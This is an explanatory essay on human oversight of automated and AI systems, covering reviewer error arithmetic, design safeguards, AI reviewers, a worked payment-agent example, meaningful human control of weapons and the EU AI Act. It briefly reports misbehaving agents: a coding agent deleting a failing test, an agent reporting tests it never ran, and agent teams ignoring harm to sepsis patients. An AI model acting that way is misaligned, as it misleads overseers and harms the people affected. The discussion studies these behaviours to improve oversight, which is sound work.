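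Newer experiments with generative AI show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, and people checked only small samples of the agents' work.

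Why a reviewer can make things worse is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a machine is wrong in a share p of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share q of its wrong decisions but spoils a share f of its right ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if

p × q > (1 − p) × f.

With the hotel reviews, people changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, a net loss of 4 in every 100 reviews. If a machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the reviewer corrects 60% of its errors, the reviewer must spoil fewer than about 6 in every 10,000 right decisions to reduce errors overall, and few people are that accurate. But the two kinds of mistake may not be equally harmful. Shutting down a plant needlessly does much less harm than letting it explode, so a reviewer who often stops it without cause could still be worth having.

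Some human factors researchers have reluctantly concluded that a machine should take over a high-stakes decision only if it makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient expert. They reason that people stay alert when a machine is plainly unreliable, and that it hardly matters if nobody checks one that is nearly perfect, such as an automatic gearbox. Machines in between are dangerous because they are good enough for people to trust but still worse than an expert.

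This rule is sensible for individual decisions, but it is based on the error rate per decision and doesn't account for volume. A system with a tenth of an expert's error rate that handles a hundred times as many cases makes ten times as many errors, perhaps all within a few hours. Above the threshold, having a person approve each decision may be pointless, but it may still be important that someone can stop the system.

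The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This comparison was exploratory, and those experiments may have differed in other ways. The result still suggests asking which part of a task needs a person, instead of having someone check everything.

### Removing the need to intervene

The surest way to prevent a bad takeover is to design the system so that no one has to take over. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. People can shut the process down themselves if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. Where faults develop too fast for that, she thought the plant should be built only if its automatic response was reliable or the consequences of failure were acceptable. Automatic stops work badly where stopping is dangerous, as in an aircraft, or where many machines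 stop at once, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco.

Designers can also restrict a machine to conditions it handles well. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which pays for the treatment of injuries, receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. In 2018 it was preparing software that could accept simple claims, such as one for stitching a cut, and would pass complex or incomplete ones to staff. The software could not decline claims, so nobody would have to look for people it had wrongly refused. It could still accept claims it shouldn't, which would cost the corporation money. The corporation sets the score above which the software accepts a claim, so it could also later lower that score too far and not notice that the software was accepting claims that weren't simple.

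Mathematical proof can replace some checking of software. Programmers commonly look for faults by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, but they can't try every possible input. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into exact specifications and wrote proofs that the compiled programs met them. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. One of the bugs Claude found appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, conditions that ordinary testing would be unlikely to try.

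The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He argues that it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. This removes the problem of reviewer fatigue, since the checker applies the same standard to every proof. People still have some work to do. When Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify the encryption code of the messaging app Signal, the agents flagged 1% of the code for people to review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*.

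A proof covers only what its specification states. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees for the 123 libraries apply to particular entry points, to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a model of one type of computer. The proofs show that a program won't crash under those conditions, but not that it does what its users want. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that someone must first define how an application should behave, and that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use it. People therefore write and check specifications instead of reading code. This is less work, but a mistake in a specification affects every program proved against it.

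### Keeping the person engaged

One way to keep a person ready to take over is to automate the analysis but leave the choice of action to them, since the harm from a failure seems to grow most when automation moves from analysis to choosing the action. Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to do this with AI agents. Users could record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so it doesn't anchor them. At a risky step, the agent could offer several options instead of one to accept or reject, or the interface could prompt users to say what evidence would change their minds.

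These measures address automation bias and the loss of situation awareness, but they take time, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. They also conflict with the findings of the meta-analyses, because leaving the choice to a person makes the average result worse if the AI is better at choosing. These drawbacks are worth accepting where a failure would be disastrous and the person can do the task without help, but hardly for a task like sorting hotel reviews.

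Adaptive automation changes the division of work as the person's workload changes. In an early experiment that Bainbridge describes, Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. This suggests that automation helps most when people are busy. Chu and Rouse built a system on that principle. The computer took over decisions when one other task was waiting for an operator steering by hand, or when three were waiting for an operator using the autopilot.

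Such a system has to measure workload as it changes, and the person always has to know which tasks the computer is doing. Otherwise both may neglect a task, as in a human team that hasn't settled who does what. People also don't always use the help as designers intend. Sinaiko observed in 1972 that they let the computer do most of the work when workloads were light, and overrode it much more often when they were heavy.

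Adaptive automation can also return work to people when they have too little to do. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people who briefly went back to monitoring engines by hand were later better at noticing when the automatic monitor failed. This is a promising way to reduce complacency, although the flight task was a simple laboratory simulation.

Coactive design, a method developed by Matthew Johnson and his colleagues, starts from the ways people and machines depend on each other. Designers break a task into steps and list who could perform each one and who could help. They ask whether the machine can do the step alone, can do it but not reliably, or needs assistance. They use the answers to decide what the person and the machine must each be able to see and predict about the other, and what each must be able to tell the other to do. For example, if a robot can usually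 find a door handle but sometimes mistakes a shadow for one, the designers would have it show the operator where it thinks the handle is and let the operator move the marker before the robot reaches out. The operator can then correct that step without taking over the whole arm.

Johnson's team used the method in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition for disaster-response robots, and came second in the 2015 final. The result shows that the method can work in practice, but not how much the design contributed compared with the team's skill. The analysis also takes a lot of work and covers only the kinds of help that designers think of.

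### Making failures visible

People can't correct a failure that they don't notice. Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a controller that gets slowly worse is hard to catch. For example, a controller that has lost its temperature sensor should signal the loss instead of continuing with an estimate that looks like a reading. Human performance tends to decline gradually under strain. The Fitts tradition counts this "graceful degradation" as an advantage of people over machines, but Bainbridge thought it was the wrong model for automation.

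The rule works well for faults that a machine can detect in itself, such as a dead sensor, but does little when the machine is wrong without any internal sign of it. An AI agent that misreads an invoice may describe the wrong payment as fluently as it would a correct one. Detecting this kind of failure requires separate evidence. Mitchell and colleagues propose comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw record of its actions, which would expose an agent that reported a test it had never run.

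Alarms help with rare events, and Bainbridge wanted "alarms on alarms" where necessary, so that the failure of one would set off another. But a serious fault can trigger dozens at once, and so many flashing red lights confuse people, so she also wanted some automatic analysis of which alarm matters. She supported wiring the displays of the most important readings directly to the instruments, so that operators used to computer screens can still see those readings when the computer fails. A screen that is ideal for normal running can hide the start of an abnormal condition, because it leaves out everything that normal running doesn't require.

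Bainbridge's rule that a computer should decide at a pace people can follow also applies to AI agents. One workable way to apply it is batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes together. The developer at the online shop would then review one complete repair instead of forty separate requests. Slowing the agent down loses some of the benefit of using it, so it makes sense when the agent is about to delete a database, but not every time it opens a file.

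### Keeping skills alive

Manual practice and simulators can maintain skills, and for AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without help. They also recommend rotating people between assisted and unassisted work, enforcing breaks, and dividing long-running tasks into shifts. Rotation reduces output whenever someone works without the machine. It also requires enough manual work to practise on, which is less likely to remain as automation spreads.

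A company can test whether its overseers still notice errors by planting some. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries, and suggest that a company could respond to a missed one by giving the overseer a break, a different task or more training. This is consistent with Bainbridge's warning against making a controller fail on purpose, because the company adds the error to the work waiting for review and blocks it from taking effect, without making the machine less reliable. Anthropic's test with a dangerous command worked in much the same way.

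Planted errors have to resemble real ones, or a high detection rate means little. Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people find common targets more easily, so the measured rate will tend to be too high. Signals that are easier to collect include reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all of this is workplace surveillance, and that people may start acting to improve their measured results. For example, a reviewer who knows that the company records review time can leave a page open without reading it.

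They listed these measures, drawn from research on other kinds of work, but did not test them together on AI agents. The evidence is strongest for the problems the measures address. How much each measure helps, and for how long, is mostly unknown.

### Rationing attention

A reviewer's time should go to the cases where it prevents the most harm. If p and q are again the chances that an action is wrong and that the reviewer catches it, L is the cost of the error and the review takes t minutes, each minute saves on average

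p × q × L / t.

An error that someone can easily undo has a small L, so an escalation rule should consider reversibility as well as risk. Sending an email to a client deserves more attention than changing a draft, even if the agent is equally likely to get either wrong. The rule's weakness is that someone has to estimate p. If the agent does, the worst cases, where it is confidently wrong, never reach a person.

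A limit on the rate of actions restricts how much damage a system can do in such cases before someone notices. The maximum number of bad actions is the permitted rate multiplied by the time it takes to notice and stop them. The limit works even if nobody predicted the type of fault, but it slows the system down at busy times, when people most want to raise the limit.

Rationing can also move the work to someone else. By October 2026, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible security flaws with its AI models and had manually reviewed only about 6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It then offered maintainers of open-source projects a tool to scan their own code and sort the findings, and sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. This shortened Anthropic's queue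 partly by giving maintainers such as Daniel Stenberg more to review. Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports and analysed 34, of which 19 described no vulnerability.

Every rule for sorting cases still requires spare staff to handle bursts of escalations. Their idle hours look like waste in an ordinary week, so managers are tempted to cut these staff.

### Machines that review machines

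AI models can read far more than people can, and they don't get bored. Anthropic tested its models on 21 known logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the bugs without help, and 20 when researchers told it which rule to check. The newer Mythos 5.2 found 15 without help. Some models had memorized some of the bugs in training, but Mythos 5.2 also found five of the nine that no model had memorized.

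The jump from 11 to 20 suggests that writing down rules is a good use of human time. Once a person has written a rule, a machine can apply it to every case, so a reviewer doesn't have to apply it afresh each time.

But someone has to check the AI reviewer too, and using another AI raises the same problem. More reviewers help only if their errors differ. Suppose an agent is wrong in 1% of cases and an AI reviewer misses 10% of those errors. If the reviewer's misses don't depend on what caused the errors, 0.1% of cases end up wrong. But if half of the agent's errors come from a blind spot that the reviewer shares, it misses all of those and 10% of the rest, so 0.55% of cases end up wrong. Adding a third copy of the same model would hardly help, because every copy would miss the 0.5% that come from the shared blind spot.

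A chain of automated checkers can end at one simple enough for people to examine. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, in roughly 17 million lines of code that no human could read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that mathematicians can still trust the proof because the proof language Lean uses a small program, the kernel, to check each logical step. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This works because logic has exact rules, and a kernel cannot decide questions that lack them, such as whether an invoice is honest.

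Teams of AI agents also have a problem that a single agent doesn't. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared how one agent and a team of a manager and eight programmers handled the same task, with all agents running on the same model. In one task, they had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not meet both goals, because treating just the 27 sepsis patients needed to reach 95% would have brought the average cost to $1,445, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

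With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a company can't infer a team's behavior from how the underlying model behaves alone or how the same team did on another task.

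Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, and when they saw that it would harm patients, they more often ignored the harm or treated it as someone else's job. Differences in whether agents tested the software, discovered the harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less in the news task. These are statistical associations, based on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts.

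Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models. Teams did best when the manager wrote a safety requirements document and one agent was in charge of the whole system's safety and could change anyone's code. These teams came close to the single agent's results in nearly every case. The experiments used only Claude models, and a single agent is itself an imperfect standard. Still, the finding fits psychological research showing that people also tend to make less effort when they share a monitoring task. A company that adds a second reviewer, human or machine, should therefore specify which reviewer is responsible for the outcome.

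### A payment agent

Suppose a company's AI agent pays 10,000 supplier invoices a day, averaging $2,000 each. At first, staff approve every payment above $1,000. They review 3,000 payments a day, which takes 50 hours of staff time at one minute each. A minute is enough to see that an invoice looks normal, but not to find out whether a fraudster has changed the bank details on it.

In a redesigned system, the agent can pay by itself only if the invoice matches an order and a delivery record and the money goes to an account the supplier has used before. A mathematical proof shows that the software can't pay the same invoice number twice or exceed the amount of the order. An AI reviewer uses the staff's written rules to check mismatches where the payment is easy to reverse. A person handles every payment that is both risky and hard to reverse, and calls the supplier on a known number before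 seeing the agent's recommendation.

| Payments | Number a day | Who checks them | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything matches | 9,400 | Software; staff check a random 100 for one minute each | 1.7 hours |
| Mismatch, easy to reverse | 450 | AI reviewer, which passes 50 to staff for six minutes each | 5 hours |
| New account or large sum, hard to reverse | 150 | Staff, for 12 minutes each | 30 hours |

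The work falls from 50 hours to just under 37, even though each risky payment gets twelve times as much attention. Suppose two of the 9,400 matching payments are wrong on a typical day. Checking all 9,400 for a minute each would take 157 hours, and if staff caught 60% of the errors, that would be about 131 hours of work per error caught. That labor would cost far more than the average payment is worth. The random sample will rarely include one of these errors, but if a fault made 3% of payments wrong, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong payment.

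Most suppliers can wait a day for their money, so the software stops all payments when something unusual happens, such as a sudden rise in payments to one supplier. It also limits payments to 1,500 an hour. Suppose a fault got past the automatic stop and made the agent try to send 100,000 payments an hour, and people took half an hour to notice. The limit would reduce the money at risk from $100 million to $1.5 million.

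Seven people working eight hours each have about 19 hours a day to spare. Suppose a bank renumbers its accounts and 800 extra payments need a phone call on the same day. Those calls would take 160 hours, or more than eight days of the team's spare time. If the software groups cases with a common cause, one check with the bank might settle 600 of the payments, leaving 40 hours of calls, or about two days. The company could also train other accounts staff to help, which would give them some practice with the manual work.

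Each week, the company plants 12 false invoices among the roughly 1,000 cases that reach staff, and blocks payment of the false ones whatever staff decide. If staff catch 45 of the first 60, their detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. Five weeks of testing is therefore enough to reveal a serious problem, but not to compare one employee with another. One named manager is responsible for the results and can stop the agent.

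The design still depends on the records being true. An employee working with a dishonest supplier could enter an order and a delivery record for goods that never arrived. The invoice would match both, the software would pay it, and the proof would remain valid. Someone would have to count the boxes in the warehouse to catch this.

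## What is meaningful human control, and can rules secure it?

The manager who can stop the payment company's agent may still have little control over it if, for example, nobody has explained how the agent decides that an invoice matches an order. Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep enough understanding of what a system does, influence over it and responsibility for it. Diplomats and philosophers developed the idea mainly for weapons, and lawmakers now ask for something similar in civilian AI.

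### From a campaign demand to two conditions

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control, but had not said how much control it meant. Article 36 asked for meaningful control over every individual attack. It later said that a person who doesn't understand the situation and presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target does not have such control.

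Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre turned the demand into three requirements in a 2015 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Operators must make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful. Finally, the weapon must be designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that they can control it effectively. Horowitz and Scharre warned against a standard so strict that soldiers have hardly ever met it. The crew of a Second World War bomber, for example, chose a target but had little influence over which buildings their bombs hit.

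In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked what control means when nobody is operating the system directly. According to Liu and Xu, they built on a theory of moral responsibility by Fischer and Ravizza, which looks at how the mechanism behind a decision is linked to the person. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, summarise the two conditions that resulted:

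- **Tracking:** the system, including the people in it, responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** the system's behaviour, abilities and possible effects lead back to at least one person who designs or uses it and has a proper technical and moral understanding of it.

A reason here is a consideration for or against doing something. A machine can respond to a reason without understanding it, as a lift door does when it reopens because someone's hand is in the way.

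### A drone and a car

Suppose a commander wants to clear a route for aircraft and sends an armed drone to search ten square kilometres for an hour and attack any air defence radar it finds. Tracking requires the drone to attack a radar that threatens the aircraft, but to hold back if a bus stops beside the radar, if the radar's crew surrender or if the aircraft turn back. A drone that only recognises radar signals responds only to the first of these four reasons.

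Tracing requires someone who knows, for instance, that the drone sometimes mistakes a weather radar for a military one, and who can answer for using it where there may be weather radars. Nobody meets this condition if only the engineers know about the fault and only the commander knows about the mission.

*A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) considers cars that steer and brake while the driver supervises. It sorts the reasons such a car should respond to into moral ones, such as obeying traffic rules, strategic ones, such as going home, tactical ones, such as overtaking, and operational ones, such as steering. A car can satisfy some of these and not others, for example by changing lanes as smoothly as the driver likes while exceeding the speed limit. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) finds the same gap in AI agents, which can track a person's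 immediate reasons perfectly but fail to track more distant ones. A coding agent told to get rid of test failures might delete a failing test, which follows the instruction but defeats its purpose.

The car meets the tracing condition if the driver, or an engineer at the manufacturer, understands the car's limits and can answer for them. Telling the driver about those limits may not be enough, as the crashes on Volvo's test track showed.

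Tracking also raises the question of whose reasons count. If a driver is late and wants to speed through a village, a car that does so is responding to the driver's reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* discusses an argument that a system must respond to the reasons people ought to act on, rather than whatever motivates them. This standard correctly rules out speeding through the village, but someone has to decide what people ought to do, and the two sides in a war will disagree.

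### Why approving an action may not be control

An officer who approves one AI-selected target after another can fail both conditions. If the officer would approve any target on the screen, a reason against an attack, such as a family living in the building, cannot change the outcome, so the tracking condition fails. If the officer also doesn't know how the software chooses targets or how often it is wrong, the officer can't properly bear responsibility for the attack. Tracing then depends on whether someone else, perhaps a commander or an engineer, understands both the software and how the unit is using it.

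A system can also meet both conditions without anyone approving its actions. A car's airbag inflates within a few hundredths of a second of a crash, but engineers decided in advance which crashes should trigger it, tested it and can answer for the result. *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), similarly argues that meaningful control of weapons means taking whatever human or technical measures an operation needs, rather than requiring human interaction for its own sake.

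People can therefore exercise some control long before an attack. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) wants human control at every stage of a weapon's life, including its design and programming. For the period of use, a 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called for combining three types of control, according to Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*. The commander could limit the drone's targets, area and flying time, choose surroundings without civilians, such as open sea, and keep a radio link for calling the drone back.

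A time limit can greatly reduce the chance that a drone will have to recognise civilians, though it doesn't make the drone any better at recognising them. Suppose civilians enter the search area at random, on average once every 20 hours. The chance that any arrive is about 5% during a one-hour mission and about 70% during a 24-hour mission.

Human Rights Watch (2025) objects that people should exercise control at the time of the attack, not long before. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and both can change quickly. The organisation also points out that a kill switch is useful only if the operator has enough time to press it. The objection is strong for a drone that searches a city for a day, but weaker for the one-hour mission over open sea, where fewer of the facts behind the commander's decision are likely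 to change before the drone strikes.

### Four properties for designers

Tracking and tracing are hard to build from directly, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four more practical properties.

| Property | What it could mean for the drone |
|---|---|
| People define the situations in which it is morally acceptable for the system to operate, and it stays within them | It attacks only in the chosen area and hour, and never near a hospital |
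| People and the system have compatible pictures of each other and of the situation | The commander knows which radars the drone confuses, and the drone has the current positions of friendly troops |
| The responsible people have the ability and the authority to control the system | The radio link works, and the operator may call off the attack without asking a superior |
| The system's actions are linked to people who know they are responsible | Records show who chose the area and who approved the software, and both knew this at the time |

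The missing element in a particular case is easier to identify with these properties than with the two conditions. For example, the Patriot officer who ordered the launchers to ready had the authority to give the order but misunderstood what it would do. However, the properties don't specify how accurate a commander's understanding has to be, or how long an operator needs to call off an attack.

### Is the term too vague to use?

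Diplomats have used "meaningful", "significant", "effective" and "appropriate" to describe the human role without agreeing on how the terms differ. Two governments can endorse meaningful human control when one means that a person approves every shot and the other means that a person decides to switch the weapon on.

Defenders can reply that law often works with open terms. Courts and armies have gradually clarified what "reasonable" and "excessive" mean. A fixed number of seconds for every decision would be too long for some and too short for others. Researchers have also begun to measure control in particular settings. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares how people drive a partly automated car with how much control they report having. Drivers can feel in control when they aren't, so their reports would be of little use without the driving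 data.

Part of the disagreement is about policy rather than wording. *Filling the Empty Box*, published by the European Society of International Law, notes that the arguments for meaningful human control largely coincide with those for banning autonomous weapons. A government that wants such weapons therefore has a reason to resist the term, however precise its definition.

### Does it demand what people can't do?

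A missile flying at 300 metres per second reaches a ship about 17 seconds after the ship detects it at 5 kilometres. If ten arrive together, the crew has less than two seconds for each. A rule requiring a person to approve every shot would leave the ship undefended.

One answer is for the captain to decide in advance when to switch on the automatic defence, in which direction it may fire and at what kinds of object. A rule that it may fire only at fast, low-flying objects would protect most airliners, but not friendly fighter jets like those that Patriot crews shot down in 2003. Grounded Curiosity argues instead that human input at an earlier stage can't replace control during use, so armies may have to design and use autonomous weapons at human speed.

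Slowing down is reasonable for planned attacks, where the attacker usually chooses the timing, but it could be fatal for the ship. An army that slows down also has to trust that its enemy won't gain too much by going faster, which is one reason governments want any limit to apply to everyone.

### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person in a highly automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over an accident, absorbs the moral and legal blame for it. This protects the technology and the company behind it.

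The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits this pattern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Yet Uber's programming and staffing decisions had left more up to the operator. The operator was also distracted, so the blame was not entirely misplaced. The case shows that the law can deal more easily with one person's inattention than with a series of design decisions by many people.

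A rule that requires a human in control could make this worse, because it supplies a person to blame. Supporters of the tracing condition can reply that the condition does the opposite, because it requires a person who understood the system and was in a position to take responsibility, not just someone near the machine. This is a good answer in theory, but in practice a company can have an operator sign a form confirming that they understand the system, and a court may find the form more persuasive than an argument about reaction times.

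### The Pentagon and the Red Cross

The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". Its main policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that a person need not control the weapon by hand. A commander who decides where, when and why to launch the drone may already have exercised enough judgment.

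After launch, sensors and a general description of the target trigger the strike, so the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where (ICRC, 2026). The ICRC wants a treaty to restrict such weapons, but not to ban them all.

| | Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that target people | No ban, but senior officials must review them | Ban |
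| Unpredictable weapons | Realistic testing must show that they work as intended | Ban |
| Other autonomous weapons | Must keep to the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for input | Only against objects that are military by nature, with further limits on their use |
| Legal force | American policy, which the Pentagon can change | Binding on every state that joins |

Unlike a tank, which is military by nature, a farmhouse is a military target only while soldiers use it, and an autonomous weapon may not detect that they have left. The ICRC's August 2026 proposals would therefore bar such weapons from attacking farmhouses at all.

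The directive and the ICRC's position overlap on limits of time and area. They differ most over whether autonomous weapons may target people, and over who decides how much human control is enough. Under the directive, senior officials can allow an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets if they are satisfied with its design and testing. The ICRC would rule out such a weapon however well it performed.

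### What governments agreed in 2026

Countries negotiate on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In early September 2026, its group of experts finished three years of work by agreeing on the possible elements of a future instrument.

Some of the hardest bargaining was over the human role. The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* reports that the March draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기*, a Korean account of the final session, reports that the order changed to "control and human judgment". The United States, Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea supported the change. Egypt objected that control means something only if judgment comes first, and that the new order might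 let a state comply just by fitting a safety device. Ireland and Norway then secured an extra sentence saying that, however people exercise control, they must judge what measures the law requires and carry them out.

That sentence addresses much of Egypt's worry, but governments still read the text differently. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript.

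Another dispute concerned the phrase "specific group of targets". Weapons that people aim at such a group fall outside the description of an autonomous weapon. Pakistan feared that a general profile, such as people carrying weapons, might count as a group, which would exempt a machine that selects its own targets from the rules. Before the report was adopted, the chair answered that the phrase covers only a group that the attackers themselves have picked out, such as a particular formation, and not a category within which the machine selects targets. This closes the loophole if states accept the chair's reading, but that reading is in the meeting record rather than in the phrase itself.

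Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticises the removal of references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These cuts weaken the parts that would support tracing, because nobody can answer for a weapon whose behaviour they can neither predict nor explain. However, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting a week later, the chair says that the agreed measures still require people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects.

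When the treaty's review conference took up the text, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on new rules. After overnight bargaining, the conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026 with a weaker result. Countries agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. The experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend the instrument's legal form, according to the Turkish outlet Anews.

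About 100 countries wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations.

Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law places duties on states and people, not machines, and may leave nobody accountable when a machine chooses the target. Austria warned at the preparatory meeting that without a treaty, each country would interpret the law in its own way. The ICRC adds that common rules would spare developers costly redesigns.

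Russia replied that the law of war already applies in full, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States wanted more time to work out how existing law applies. India, which supported further talks, said that countries face different security situations and that rules should not stigmatise new technology.

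Russia is right that no army may lawfully attack civilians with an autonomous weapon today. But existing law doesn't specify how long a drone may search or what its commander must know about its faults, and if each state decides these things for itself, most of what a common standard could add is lost. If autonomous weapons turn out to be more accurate, that would be a reason to permit the accurate ones rather than to have no shared limits.

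The countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, for example through the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. They could then agree on stronger rules, but the states with the most advanced weapons might stay out, as the United States, Russia and China did with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines.

### Europe's rules for civilian AI

The European Union's AI Act excludes purely military systems. Its Article 14 covers high-risk civilian ones, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting.

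The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The article also requires the system's design to help them stay aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. Another article requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

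The Act as passed in 2024 would have applied Article 14 from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay. The European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed moving the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 mostly covers what overseers must be able to do and sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, examines what else oversight requires. It adopts the four conditions from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, which concern power, information, freedom to act and intentions, and uses cases to show how each can be missing.

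In 2020, the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Many doctors using IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had too little time or understanding of the system to challenge unsafe advice.

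Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm at Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they were overworked and poorly trained, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An inspector who looked only at the software would have missed these problems, because the override function worked.

Bad intentions can come from an organization's targets as well as from personal malice. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management set targets that rewarded sending more of them, and many went out without proper review.

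Even attentive overseers may not correct the faults that lawmakers care about. The EDPS describes experiments by the Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first. Explanations may not help either. In a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate.

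The EDPS therefore recommends that organisations give staff enough time for each review and protect those who override the system. It also says that organisations should treat a system as though it were making the decisions by itself if people rely heavily on its recommendations.

### Can a rule for oversight make a bad system acceptable?

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks such rules can do harm. In a 2022 article, Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer criticism of a system by pointing to the person who checks it. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

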